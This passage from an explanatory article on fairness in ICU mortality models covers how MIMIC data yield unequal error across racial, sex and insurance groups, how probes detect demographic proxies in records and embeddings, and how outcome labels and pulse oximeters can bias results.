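Another option is to merge the smaller groups. *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality* describes a MIMIC-III model whose developers tried to make it miss the same share of deaths among 23,263 White patients as among 5,197 "nonwhite" ones. Merging makes the estimate more stable but can hide large differences within the combined group. OASIS predicted about 50% too many deaths among Black patients in MIMIC-III and only about 5% too many among Asian patients, so a single figure for nonwhite patients would be wrong for both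 groups.

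## How model bias, small samples and noisy outcomes produce unequal error

An audit can find that a model makes more mistakes for one group of patients than for another without revealing why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Collecting data from more patients, for example, helps only if the model had too few to learn from. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) split the difference in error between two groups into model bias, variance and noise, and applied this decomposition to clinical notes from MIMIC-III.

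### The decomposition

Suppose researchers train the same type of model many times, each time on a different random sample of patients. For any patient record, the main prediction is the one that most of these models make. The optimal prediction is the best possible guess from that record: death if more than half of the patients with such a record die, and survival otherwise. Chen and colleagues define three terms:

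- Noise (N) is the error of the optimal prediction. It exists because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Bias (B) is the error of the main prediction, judged against the optimal one. It arises when the type of model cannot fit the data well. The term is statistical and does not imply prejudice.
- Variance (V) is the average disagreement between the individual models and the main prediction. It tends to be larger when there are few patients to learn from.

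Averaging each term over the patients in group a gives

expected error in group a = N_a + B_a + V_a

gap between groups 0 and 1 = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The formula applies to the overall error rate, the false-positive rate and the share of missed cases. The differences can cancel out, so two groups may have equal error for different reasons.

Suppose 20% of patients with a certain record die. The optimal prediction is survival, so the noise is 20%. If nine in ten models predict survival for these patients and one in ten predicts death, the bias is zero and the variance is 10%. The expected error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. This is less than the 30% sum of noise and variance because a model that departs from the optimal prediction is sometimes right. The formula accounts for this by giving noise a lower weight, so that it contributes 16 points here instead of 20. That weight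 depends on the model, so the noise term for yes-or-no predictions partly depends on the model too. For mean squared error, which the formula also covers, the noise term does not depend on the model.

Chen, in *Machine Learning for Equitable Healthcare*, a lecture that covers this work, gives a simpler version. A group may get worse predictions because it is much smaller (variance), because its data contain patterns that need a more complex model (bias) or because its measurements are less reliable (noise). Chen and colleagues' poster for the 2018 paper matches each source of error with a test and a remedy:

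| Source of the gap | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Try models of different complexity | A different type of model |
| Variance | Train on samples of increasing size | More patients |
| Noise | Estimate the lowest achievable error | More variables |

### Learning curves

A shortage of patients in the test set makes a gap hard to measure, as the small numbers of deaths in the MIMIC-III audits showed. A shortage in the training set can make the model itself worse for a group. To estimate this second effect, Chen and colleagues train on progressively larger samples, measure each group's error on other patients and fit the curve

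error in group a = α_a × n_a^(−β_a) + δ_a,

where n_a is the number of training patients from the group. The first term shrinks as patients are added, at a speed set by β_a, and it represents mainly variance. The floor δ_a is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and it combines noise with any bias that more data cannot remove.

In an invented example, a large group has an error of 11.5% and a small group, with 400 training patients, has an error of 17.5%. Two different curves fit the small group's figure equally well:

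- 0.10 + 1.5/√n. With 1,600 patients, the group's error would fall to 13.8%, and most of the gap would disappear.
- 0.16 + 0.3/√n. With 1,600 patients, the error would fall only to 16.8%.

A single measurement cannot distinguish these cases, but repeated training on smaller samples can.

A learning curve cannot separate bias from noise, because both contribute to its floor, the error that would remain with unlimited data. Researchers can look for bias by comparing different types of model on the same patients. Estimating noise directly requires assumptions about the data, and Chen and colleagues published such estimates only for a census dataset on income. The floor is also uncertain, because it is extrapolated beyond the available sample sizes. Two groups' curves can cross, so a gap in error that narrows at first may widen again with more data.

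### Predicting death from MIMIC-III notes

For the MIMIC-III experiment, Chen and colleagues selected 25,879 adults who had spent more than 48 hours in intensive care. They predicted death in hospital from the notes from the first 48 hours, excluding discharge notes. Their model was a logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. It did not receive race as a separate input, and its AUROC was 0.81.

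The researchers measured error as the average distance between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. The error differed significantly between the five racial groups (p < 0.001). It was highest for the "Other" group and lowest for Hispanic patients, and relatively few of the 95% intervals overlapped. The group estimates and intervals appear only in a plot, whose axis runs from 16% to 22%. The intervals may be too narrow because they come from five-fold cross-validation, in which the five models share most of their training patients.

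Group size does not explain these differences in error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error even though they made up only about 3% of the cohort, compared with 71% for White patients.

Death rates could explain much more of the difference in error between groups. A group's overall error is a weighted average of the error among patients who died and the error among those who survived. Models are usually much less accurate for patients who die, so a group with a higher death rate has a higher overall error even if the error rates for deaths and for survivors are the same in every group. The last column of the table illustrates this with invented average errors of 65% among deaths and 10% among survivors in every group.

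| Group | Patients | Died in hospital | Error from death rate alone (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 832 | 10.3% | 15.7% |
| Black | 2,327 | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| White | 18,377 | 13.4% | 17.4% |
| Asian | 583 | 14.2% | 17.8% |
| "Other" | 3,761 | 18.4% | 20.1% |

Under this assumption, death rates alone produce a spread of more than 4 points and put "Other" and Hispanic patients at the two extremes, as in the experiment. Chen and colleagues' separate results for false positives and missed deaths support this explanation, since most of the groups' intervals overlapped. Asian patients were the exception, with many false positives but few missed deaths. However, overlapping intervals do not prove that the groups are equal, because only about 86 Hispanic and 83 Asian patients died.

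Death rates cannot explain the difference in error between Black and Hispanic patients. The two groups differ by 0.3 points in the illustration, but Chen and colleagues report very different errors for them. This is the experiment's best evidence of a racial gap caused by something other than death rates.

On MIMIC-IV, Al Noman and colleagues also found that the same fairness method could look quite different depending on whether they judged it by accuracy, recall or false-positive rate.

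When Chen and colleagues enlarged the MIMIC-III training set, error fell in every group and appeared to level off. Some of the gaps between pairs of groups narrowed, so variance contributed to those gaps. They did not publish their estimates of where each group's error would level off, which would have shown how much of each gap would remain with unlimited data.

Chen and colleagues also looked for types of patient with especially large gaps in error rate between racial and ethnic groups. A topic model sorted the words in the notes into 50 topics and estimated how much of each patient's notes belonged to each topic. For the cancer topic, the error rate was 12.3% for Hispanic patients, 18.5% for White patients, 21.6% for Asian patients, 25.4% for Black patients and 30.2% for "Other". More training data did not reliably reduce these errors, so they recommended adding variables such as laboratory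 results and a more detailed medical history.

That advice is reasonable, but the error rates are based on very little data. In a follow-up study of the same patients, *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?* (2019), Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi found that cancer made up about 1.5% of the topic content for both Black and Hispanic patients. If the share was similar in the earlier topic model, the error rate for Hispanic patients is based on the equivalent of about 12 patients' notes, and the rate for Black patients on about 35.

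### Sex and insurance in two hospital settings

The follow-up compared error by race, sex and insurance in two prediction tasks. To predict deaths in intensive care, the researchers used the MIMIC-III cohort of 25,879 patients and a similar model based on 5,000 words. To predict psychiatric readmission within 30 days, they used 4,214 notes from 3,202 patients who stayed at an unnamed New England hospital between 2011 and 2015.

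The intensive-care model had an AUROC of 0.84, or 0.85 when it also received age, race, sex and insurance. Its error rate was higher for women than men, and much higher for publicly insured patients than privately insured patients. In the psychiatric data, the error rate was higher for privately insured patients. It was also highest for women and for Black patients, but those differences were not statistically significant.

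Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi report that the sex and insurance gaps in MIMIC-III are statistically significant, but again show the intervals only in plots. They split the same patients at random 50 times. As with the delirium models, repeated splits can make a small gap look more certain than it is.

The models again made more errors for the group in which the outcome was more common. In intensive care, this was publicly insured patients, who died more often, and in the psychiatric hospital it was privately insured patients, who returned more often. The researchers instead suggest that notes better describe patients who use a setting regularly, but they identify these same two groups as the regular users, so better notes would not explain their higher error. The public group also combines Medicare with Medicaid, so the result mostly reflects older patients and is weak evidence about people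 on low incomes.

Death rates explain less of the sex gap because they were nearly equal for women and men in the benchmark's mortality cohort. Röösli and colleagues found no notable sex difference in a model that used vital signs and laboratory values, so the gap may come from the notes. The follow-up did not fit learning curves by sex and recommends only better data collection and better models in general.

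### Choosing a remedy

More patients help when variance causes the gap. In a dataset of book reviews, Chen, Johansson and Sontag found higher error for female authors, whose books accounted for only 18% of the reviews. The fitted learning curves levelled off at almost the same error for both sexes, so they concluded that collecting more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap. For MIMIC-III, additional patients would have to come from another database, and the learning curves predict the benefit only if the new patients resemble the old ones. eICU has no notes, so it cannot supply patients for this task.

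In preliminary tests, Chen, Johansson and Sontag found that training a separate model for each group increased error in both groups, because each model had fewer examples and could not learn from the other group.

If model bias causes the gap in error between groups, a more flexible model may help. Fairness constraints and corrections often add bias for one group, so Chen, Johansson and Sontag recommend them only when there is reason to think that the original bias is already as low as possible.

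Noise calls for better variables, and no change to a representation can remove it. A representation R is computed from the record X, so R = g(X) for some function g. Any prediction h(R) is therefore also a prediction from the record, h(g(X)), which means that

lowest possible error using R ≥ lowest possible error using X

in every group. Transforming the record can discard information about the outcome but cannot add any.

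Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that when noise differs between groups, a model without additional information can have equal expected errors only if it has more bias or variance than the optimal model. For example, if the lowest possible error is 8% in one group and 12% in another, a new representation of the same data can equalize the errors only by making predictions worse for the first group. Some methods equalize errors by randomizing predictions for the group with the lower error, which the researchers consider ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as severity scoring.

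A new representation can still reduce bias or variance, for example by making patterns easier to learn from few patients. If it narrows the gap in error between groups without increasing error in any group, the gap was not entirely due to noise.

### Errors in the outcome label

The decomposition treats the recorded outcome as the truth, and Chen, Johansson and Sontag explicitly exclude biased labels from their analysis. Such labels can hide a real gap or create a false one. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors code it for 90 in group 1 and 60 in group 2. If a model detects 80% of the coded cases in each group, its measured recall is the same for both.

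- If the model misses every uncoded case, its true recall is 72% in group 1 and 48% in group 2, and the recorded labels hide the gap.
- If it detects uncoded cases just as often, its true recall is 80% in both groups. But the labels turn 8 correct detections in group 1 and 32 in group 2 into false alarms.

The mortality task has a similar problem, because a patient who leaves hospital and dies the next day counts as a survivor. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of adult disease characteristics and mortality on MIMIC-III*, counted deaths during and after each adult's last hospital admission:

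| Main diagnosis in MIMIC-III | Died in hospital | Died within 90 days of discharge | Share of these deaths after discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 5,697 | 3,142 | 36% |
| Septicaemia | 952 | 314 | 25% |
| Heart failure | 182 | 153 | 46% |
| Bleeding in the brain | 334 | 83 | 20% |

Some of the later deaths are not labelling errors, because the patients recovered and then died of something else. But the share of later deaths differs so much by diagnosis that the label will miss different shares of deaths in groups with different illnesses.

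Discharge to hospice is a clearer case, because doctors already expect these patients to die. *Examining the Role of Race in End-of-Life Care* (Siddiqui, Bouhassira and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,259 deaths and 398 discharges to hospice among 9,083 intensive-care patients at the MIMIC hospital in 2019 and 2020, after the period MIMIC-III covers. An in-hospital mortality label would count all 398 as survivors.

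Hospice use can also differ by race. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment and Hospice Referral*, a study of severe brain injury that did not use MIMIC, reports hospice referral rates of 5.3% for White patients and 1.4% for Black patients. If the difference ran in the same direction in Boston, counting hospice deaths would raise observed mortality more for White patients. That would widen the calibration gap that Sarkar and colleagues found, in which OASIS overestimated deaths more for Black patients than for White patients.

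Using in-hospital death as the outcome label can change how hospitals compare. *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality* (Law, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) covered 2.55 million Medicare patients with sepsis nationally. After adjustment, safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and underinsured people, had 9% higher odds of in-hospital death than other hospitals, but almost the same odds of death within 30 days. They also discharged fewer patients to hospice, so more of their dying patients died in the hospital.

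The benchmark's phenotype labels have other weaknesses. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that MIMIC-III links the billing codes behind them to the whole hospital visit, not to the intensive-care stay. A patient can therefore have a positive label for a condition that arose after they left intensive care. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) treats predicting diagnosis codes more as an operational task that could help a billing department than as a way to identify disease. The labels can also miss conditions that doctors fail to diagnose. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi point to research showing that doctors underdiagnose chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, one of the 25 conditions, in women. Researchers still use these labels. *LLM4EHR* (2026), for example, predicts the same 25 conditions on MIMIC-IV.

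Choosing a better label can reduce disparities that a new model or more data cannot. Chen's lecture describes a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs. At the same risk score, Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients. Predicting health needs instead of costs would have raised the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group from 14% to 26%.

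Without retraining existing MIMIC-III mortality models, researchers could test them against deaths within 90 days. This would reduce the influence of where patients die, but it would also add noise, because measurements from the first 48 hours are less predictive of deaths months later. The later deaths come from the federal file whose quality MIMIC's makers came to doubt, so some would still be missing.

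## How intensive-care data reveal race, sex and age without stating them

In Röösli and colleagues' audit, the MIMIC-III benchmark model ranked Black patients by risk less accurately than White patients, although race was not one of its inputs. A model still has some demographic information after the demographic columns are deleted, because other variables act as proxies. For example, the benchmark's 17 variables include height and weight, and men are on average taller and heavier than women.

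A proxy can be very weak on its own. Suppose the average heart rates of two groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If heart rates follow a normal distribution, a model that receives nothing else can tell the groups apart with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. But weak signals add up. With k independent measurements that each differ by d standard deviations, the best achievable value is

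AUROC = Φ(d√(k/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 17 measurements and d = 0.2, this gives 0.72. Real measurements are correlated, so 17 of them may add up to less. On the other hand, a model receives each one repeatedly over 48 hours, and trends can differ between groups too.

### How a probe works

Researchers use a probe to test whether a trained model encodes demographic information. They freeze the model, run each patient's record through it and save the resulting representation. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the protected attribute from the representation and measure its AUROC on other patients. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 means that the representation contains information about the attribute. For comparison, they can train another classifier on the raw record.

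Some researchers use a linear probe, which predicts from a weighted sum of the numbers in R. The final layer of most neural networks also computes a weighted sum, so the model could directly use any information that a linear probe can detect. A low score is weaker evidence that the information is absent than a high score is that it is present, because a different probe might still detect it.

### Race and ethnicity from four vital signs

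In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues trained classifiers directly on patient data rather than on a model's representation of it, using only heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation from the first 24 hours in intensive care. The data came from eICU, not MIMIC, and covered 9,215 White, 1,066 Black and 482 Hispanic patients.

A classifier could distinguish these groups simply because they differ in age or illness. The researchers therefore matched patients from each pair of groups on admission diagnosis, age, sex and APACHE IV severity score. Their best-tuned model, which combines many small decision trees, reached these AUROCs:

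| Matched groups | Patients per group | AUROC (± standard deviation across five test folds) |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White | 844 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| Hispanic and Black | 222 | 0.74 ± 0.03 |
| Hispanic and White | 392 | 0.67 ± 0.07 |

The differences behind these scores are small. A typical heart rate was 87 for Black patients and 84 for White patients, and a typical oxygen saturation was 99% and 98%, respectively. The matching was imperfect, leaving a median age of 59 for Black patients and 63 for White patients. This age difference does not explain the result, because the AUROC was 0.78 when the researchers repeated the test on 1,064 patients with exactly matched ages.

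They then changed the inputs to find out which measurements mattered for Black and White patients:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter | 0.72 |
| Heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation from an arterial line | 0.60 |
| Heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure from an arm cuff | 0.64 |
| Heart rate, respiratory rate, blood pressure from an arterial line | 0.63 |
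| Invasively measured values only | 0.64 |
| How often staff measured each vital sign, without the values | 0.57 |

Most of the signal came from the pulse oximeter, a clip that shines light through the skin, so skin colour can affect its readings. Some of the signal remained without the oximeter data.

Two problems make the exact figures uncertain. A logistic regression scored 0.73 with the oximeter inputs but only 0.61 with all four vital signs, although extra inputs should rarely lower a score that much. More importantly, the patients came from many hospitals, and the researchers did not match them by hospital. If hospitals that treat more Black patients use different monitors or record vital signs differently, the classifier may partly be identifying the hospital. MIMIC-III doesn't have this problem because its data come from a single hospital.

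### Hidden layers of mortality models

Liao and Voldman (2023), in *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)*, probed models trained on MIMIC-IV, then proposed a model that separates out demographic information. They trained three networks to predict in-hospital death from 48 hours of data: an LSTM, a Transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies the same small filters along the length of the record. The networks received no demographic information and predicted death with AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89.

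The probe was a small two-layer network that predicted sex, whether the patient was at least 67 years old, and whether the patient was Black or White. Liao and Voldman then applied each network and its probe to eICU without retraining either.

| Data given to the probe | Sex | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, raw measurements | 0.857 | 0.876 | 0.833 |
| MIMIC-IV, LSTM hidden layer | 0.832 | 0.860 | 0.799 |
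| MIMIC-IV, TCN hidden layer | 0.827 | 0.856 | 0.798 |
| MIMIC-IV, Transformer hidden layer | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.810 |
| eICU, LSTM hidden layer | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| eICU, TCN hidden layer | 0.701 | 0.762 | 0.746 |
| eICU, Transformer hidden layer | 0.729 | 0.786 | 0.767 |

Demographic information was always slightly harder to predict from the networks' hidden layers than from the raw measurements. Training a network to predict death therefore removed very little of this information. Networks trained to predict the SOFA organ-failure score gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on the mortality task.

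The eICU results show that the probes had learned more than peculiarities of the Boston hospital. Their scores on eICU fell least for race, by 0.04 to 0.05, and fell by about 0.12 for sex. Liao and Voldman did not investigate which measurements the probes relied on, so they could not explain the difference.

These scores are better evidence of differences between groups than of any one patient's identity. A probe with an AUROC of 0.81 might classify about 73% of each group correctly, but only about a quarter of the patients it labelled Black would be Black, because Black patients accounted for only 11% of the MIMIC-IV stays in the race comparison. The comparison also excludes nearly a quarter of all stays, in which patients were from other groups or their race was unknown.

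Liao and Voldman also added 18 variables to a SOFA model: sex, age, race and 15 chronic conditions. The model's error did not fall, which they interpret as further evidence that the measurements already contain this information. However, the error would also not fall if the extra variables did not help predict SOFA.

In *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention*, Thakur, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained five types of neural network on the MIMIC-III mortality task, using 21,156 stays. A linear probe could then predict patients' sex from the last hidden layer of all five networks.

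Thakur and colleagues show the probe's scores for sex only in a plot, but a rough minimum can be estimated from another of their experiments. When they scrambled the measurements with random projections before training, the probe's average performance fell by 23.5%. If that performance is an AUROC and the probe still scored at least 0.5 on the scrambled data, its original average must have been at least about 0.65.

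The same networks revealed 25 medical conditions, with an average AUROC of about 0.7. These included chronic conditions that had almost no association with death, such as disorders of lipid metabolism. A mortality model can therefore keep information that is of little use for predicting death.

Some demographic information is unavoidable in any accurate mortality model, because death rates differ between groups. If a representation contained only whether the patient died, and death rates in two groups were p₁ and p₂, a probe could reach

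AUROC = ½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|.

In the MIMIC-III mortality cohort, differences in death rates alone give a score of 0.58 for distinguishing patients aged 90 or more from those under 30, 0.52 for Black and White patients, and 0.50 for women and men. Liao and Voldman's scores come from MIMIC-IV and are not directly comparable, but they are far too high for this to explain. Researchers can also run a probe separately on patients who died and patients who survived. Any demographic information the probe still detects is called conditional leakage.

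### Nursing notes without explicit mentions of race

Clinical notes sometimes state a patient's race, so one precaution is to delete those words. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Write It Like You See It*, using 668,768 nursing notes from 28,032 MIMIC-III patients and 3.6 million notes from 29,807 patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. The study included only Black and White patients.

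To find the words to delete, the researchers trained a classifier to predict race and inspected the words it relied on most. They removed "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". In the Columbia notes, they also removed area codes, neighbourhoods and hospital names that served as proxies. They then combined all the notes from each patient's stay and trained new classifiers on word counts. The best one reached an AUROC of 0.83 on MIMIC-III and 0.78 at Columbia.

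The words that contributed most in MIMIC-III were of several kinds:

| | More typical of Black patients' notes | More typical of White patients' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, ecchymotic (bruised), ruddy, pale, bruising, rash |
| Illness and condition | sickle, htn (hypertension), asthma, obese, anuric (not producing urine) | grunting |
| Family and background | members (as in "family members") | husband, russian |

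Some of these terms are nearly as explicit as the deleted words. "Mongolian" probably refers to Mongolian spots, a birthmark common in babies with darker skin, and the study included newborns. "White - Russian" is one of the hospital's own labels for race. However, the AUROC was still 0.76 after the researchers removed the common skin-related words and 0.73 after they removed the 25 most predictive words for each race. The classifier also scored at least 0.77 in every MIMIC-III unit and illness group they examined, so newborns cannot account for the result.

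Individual words were weak proxies for race. Among married women, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. Using that word alone to distinguish these two groups gives a calculated AUROC of 0.57. A classifier that combines thousands of such words can do much better, so deleting a short list of them has limited effect.

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers conclude that human experts could not tell if a model were relying on race. But the comparison with the classifier is unfair. The researchers chose four notes that their model classified correctly, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50% on these notes. The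 physicians also read single notes, whereas the best classifier used all the notes from a stay.

### Measurement frequency and missing values

The timing of measurements can reveal a patient's group even if the values do not. If doctors order a blood test for 60% of one group and 50% of another, then by the same formula, a model whose only input is whether the test was done can distinguish the groups with an AUROC of 0.55. The MIMIC-III benchmark's markers for filled-in values give its networks this kind of information.

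How often staff measure vital signs seems to reveal little about a patient's demographic group. Velichkovska and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.57 using this frequency in eICU. They point out that staff take vital signs far more routinely than other measurements, which leaves little room for differences between groups. Laboratory tests depend more on a doctor's decision and might reveal more, but the researchers did not study them.

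Missing values also matter in MIMIC-III, according to Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*. They developed G-AUDIT, a method that searches a dataset for shortcuts, meaning attributes that a model could exploit instead of learning the intended task. It gives each attribute A two scores:

- Utility is how much A reveals about the outcome Y. It is their mutual information, MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H measures uncertainty.
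- Detectability is how well a classifier can infer A from the model's input data. It is the mutual information between A and the classifier's prediction of A.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it has both high detectability and high utility. Sex has high detectability, because a probe can read it easily from intensive-care data, but almost no utility for predicting mortality. Women and men in the MIMIC-III mortality cohort died at almost the same rate, so knowing a patient's sex removes less than 0.0001 of the 0.56 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient died.

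Drenkow and colleagues audited 34,386 MIMIC-III records for a task that predicts mortality from the first 24 hours of data. The 40 features included race, insurance, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and markers for missing values. Missing values accounted for many of the most detectable possible shortcuts. Missing temperatures were trivial to detect because the data contained a negative placeholder in their place. Ventilator use and drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable.

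This audit does not show that missing values reveal race, because utility measured their link to death rather than to race. Not all the detectable attributes are harmful. Ventilator use, for example, is a reasonable basis for predicting death because doctors put patients on ventilators when they are very ill. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to clinical experts to decide which attributes are legitimate.

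G-AUDIT is still useful for fairness work because it can identify attributes to check before anyone trains a model. Drenkow and colleagues ranked attributes by their detectability and by how well a probe could read them from a network trained to predict mortality. The two rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of classifier.

They also identify a risk in testing for conditional leakage. If two unrelated conditions can each cause death, they become associated among patients who died. For example, someone who died without a serious injury is more likely to have had a serious disease. A probe restricted to patients who died could find a link that does not exist in the whole population. The method therefore separates patients by outcome only when the outcome influences the data, not the reverse.

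### Language-model embeddings

Language models turn text into vectors, called embeddings, that a hospital might store for search or monitoring even if it restricts access to the notes. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested whether such vectors reveal race. They gave discharge notes from MIMIC-IV to Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and asked it to summarize each hospital stay. They then trained probes to predict race from the model's internal vectors, using a sample with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other" patients.

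The probe's accuracy depended on which vector it used. It identified the correct group about 23% of the time from the vector for the last piece of the input text, slightly above the 20% expected by chance, and about 32% of the time from the average of the vectors for the whole input. For sex, where chance is 50%, the figures were 77% and 99.7%. The near-perfect score is unsurprising because discharge notes normally refer to the patient as "he" or "she".

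A simple word-count classifier identified race 33% of the time from the doctors' own summaries, with an average AUROC of 0.66, so the language model did not create this information. Adam and colleagues reached a much higher AUROC of 0.83 with MIMIC-III nursing notes, but they had the easier task of distinguishing two groups and used all the notes from each stay.

A second study from 2026, *Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?*, appears to show that intensive-care data reveal nothing about sex. Ji, Sun and colleagues used a language model to describe 48 hours of measurements in words, then turned the description into an embedding. They tested this on MIMIC-IV, the Swiss database HiRID and a private hospital dataset. Every model they trained to predict sex gave the same answer for all patients, whether it used their embeddings, other representations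 or the measurements themselves. Age was no easier to predict from their embeddings than from the alternatives.

They interpret this as evidence that the embeddings contain almost no information about sex, but the tests may have been too weak to detect it. Liao and Voldman predicted sex from MIMIC-IV measurements with an AUROC of 0.857. The two studies selected stays and variables differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. The 50% threshold, which also caused most of the missed deaths in the benchmark mortality model, may be another reason. If most patients are men, a model can give every patient a more than 50% probability of being male and so always answer "male". It can still have an AUROC well above 0.5 if it tends to give men higher probabilities than women. The results can be used to compare methods under the same test, but they don't show that sex is absent from the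 embeddings.

### Whether a model uses the information

A probe can show that a representation contains information, but not that the model's predictions depend on it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, one for illness severity and one that is 1 for women and 0 for men. If the model calculates risk from severity alone, a probe can identify sex perfectly from the second number, but changing that number never changes a prediction. Liao and Voldman acknowledge that a model can learn demographic information without treating patients unfairly.

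Testing whether a model uses demographic information requires changing that information, or its link to the outcome, and measuring the effect on the predictions. Adam and colleagues did this with real MIMIC-III notes and an invented treatment. They selected 2,014 Black and 2,014 White adults and randomly assigned half of them a fictitious condition that made them eligible for the treatment. They then assigned the treatment to a larger share of eligible White patients, for example 80%, compared with 70% of eligible Black patients. Finally, they trained a logistic regression to predict the treatment from the redacted notes and the condition.

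When the training data had a racial gap in treatment of 10 percentage points, the model recommended the treatment 3 points less often for Black patients. With a gap of 30 points, the difference was nearly 10 points. Since only the condition and race affected who received the treatment, the model must have used racial information in the notes. But race was unusually useful in this experiment, because nothing else in the notes except the condition could help predict treatment. In a real mortality task, the notes contain much better predictors than race, so a model might rely on race less.

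Drenkow and colleagues ran a similar test by adding an artificial marker to the MIMIC-III data. The marker often matched the outcome in the training data, and they reversed that relationship in the test data. When the marker was as useful for predicting the outcome as some of the real attributes, a model's AUROC fell by up to 0.2. This is a worst case, since the marker was perfectly detectable and its link to the outcome was completely reversed.

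For a model that already exists, researchers can change the representation instead. Let w be the weights of the model's final layer and v the direction, of length 1, along which a linear probe reads race. Moving a patient's representation a distance t along v changes the model's score, before its conversion to a probability, by

t × (w · v).

If w · v is zero, the final layer does not use that direction, even if the probe predicts race from it accurately. If w · v is not zero, moving along the direction changes the prediction, but the cause is still uncertain because the same direction may also reflect kidney function, blood pressure or the type of oxygen monitor. Kidney function and blood pressure are legitimate inputs to a mortality model.

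## Separating physiology from measurement error and unequal care

A measurement can differ between groups of patients because their illnesses differ, because the instrument is less accurate for one group, because staff treated them differently, or because different kinds of patients reached intensive care. Removing racial information from a representation treats all these differences alike, so it might correct a faulty oxygen reading but also delete a sign of kidney disease.

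### Four causal paths

In the paths below, an arrow means "affects".

- Disease and physiology: group → age, living conditions or inherited traits → illness → recorded value. If one group has more chronic kidney disease, its average creatinine is higher and the record is accurate.
- Instrument error: group → skin colour → device error → recorded value. Two patients with the same blood oxygen get different readings.
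- Care: group → decisions by staff, patients and families → treatment and testing → recorded value. Treatment changes the patient's body, and testing determines whether the record contains a value at all.
- Admission: group → access to earlier care → admission to intensive care. This path changes which patients enter the database, so groups can differ in MIMIC-III even if they are alike in the wider population.

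A mortality model should use differences in illness and ignore instrument error. Differences in care are harder to classify. Information about treatment improves predictions because treatment affects who survives, but a hospital that used those predictions to allocate treatment could repeat an existing inequality.

Measurement error can also lead to unequal care, and probably did among the COVID-19 patients studied in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry*. Among 24,504 patients, oximeters overestimated blood oxygen more often in minority groups. In a subset of 8,635 patients who did not need COVID-19 treatment immediately on admission, those with overestimates got it later and returned to hospital more often, regardless of race.

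### How a pulse oximeter estimates oxygen

Oxygen saturation, one of the 17 variables in the MIMIC-III benchmark, is the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. A laboratory can measure it in blood drawn from an artery. A pulse oximeter estimates it by shining red (660 nm) and infrared (940 nm) light through a finger or ear.

Al-Halawani, Charlton and colleagues (2023), in *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*, explain the method. Haemoglobin absorbs the two colours differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. Each heartbeat also pushes extra arterial blood into the tissue, so the light that reaches the sensor varies with the pulse, while skin, bone and venous blood absorb a nearly steady amount. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal (AC) by the steady part (DC), and then takes the ratio of the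 two results:

R = (AC₆₆₀ / DC₆₆₀) / (AC₉₄₀ / DC₉₄₀).

In theory,

R = (ε₆₆₀ × l₆₆₀) / (ε₉₄₀ × l₉₄₀),

where l is the distance the light travels through the tissue and ε is how strongly the blood absorbs that colour. If S is the oxygen saturation, then for each colour

ε = S × ε(with oxygen) + (1 − S) × ε(without oxygen).

The absorption strengths are known constants, so the device could calculate S from R if it could also measure l₆₆₀/l₉₄₀, but it cannot. Manufacturers instead compare R with arterial measurements in test subjects and store the results in a table, which the device uses for every patient. A lower R gives a higher saturation.

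The table works only if l₆₆₀/l₉₄₀ is about the same in everyone. Al-Halawani and colleagues explain that melanin can alter the distance light travels, and that darker skin scatters light differently. If these effects lower R in a patient with dark skin, the device overestimates the oxygen in the blood. If melanin only dimmed each colour by a fixed fraction, R would not change, because AC and DC would fall by the same proportion.

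### Errors in the intensive-care databases

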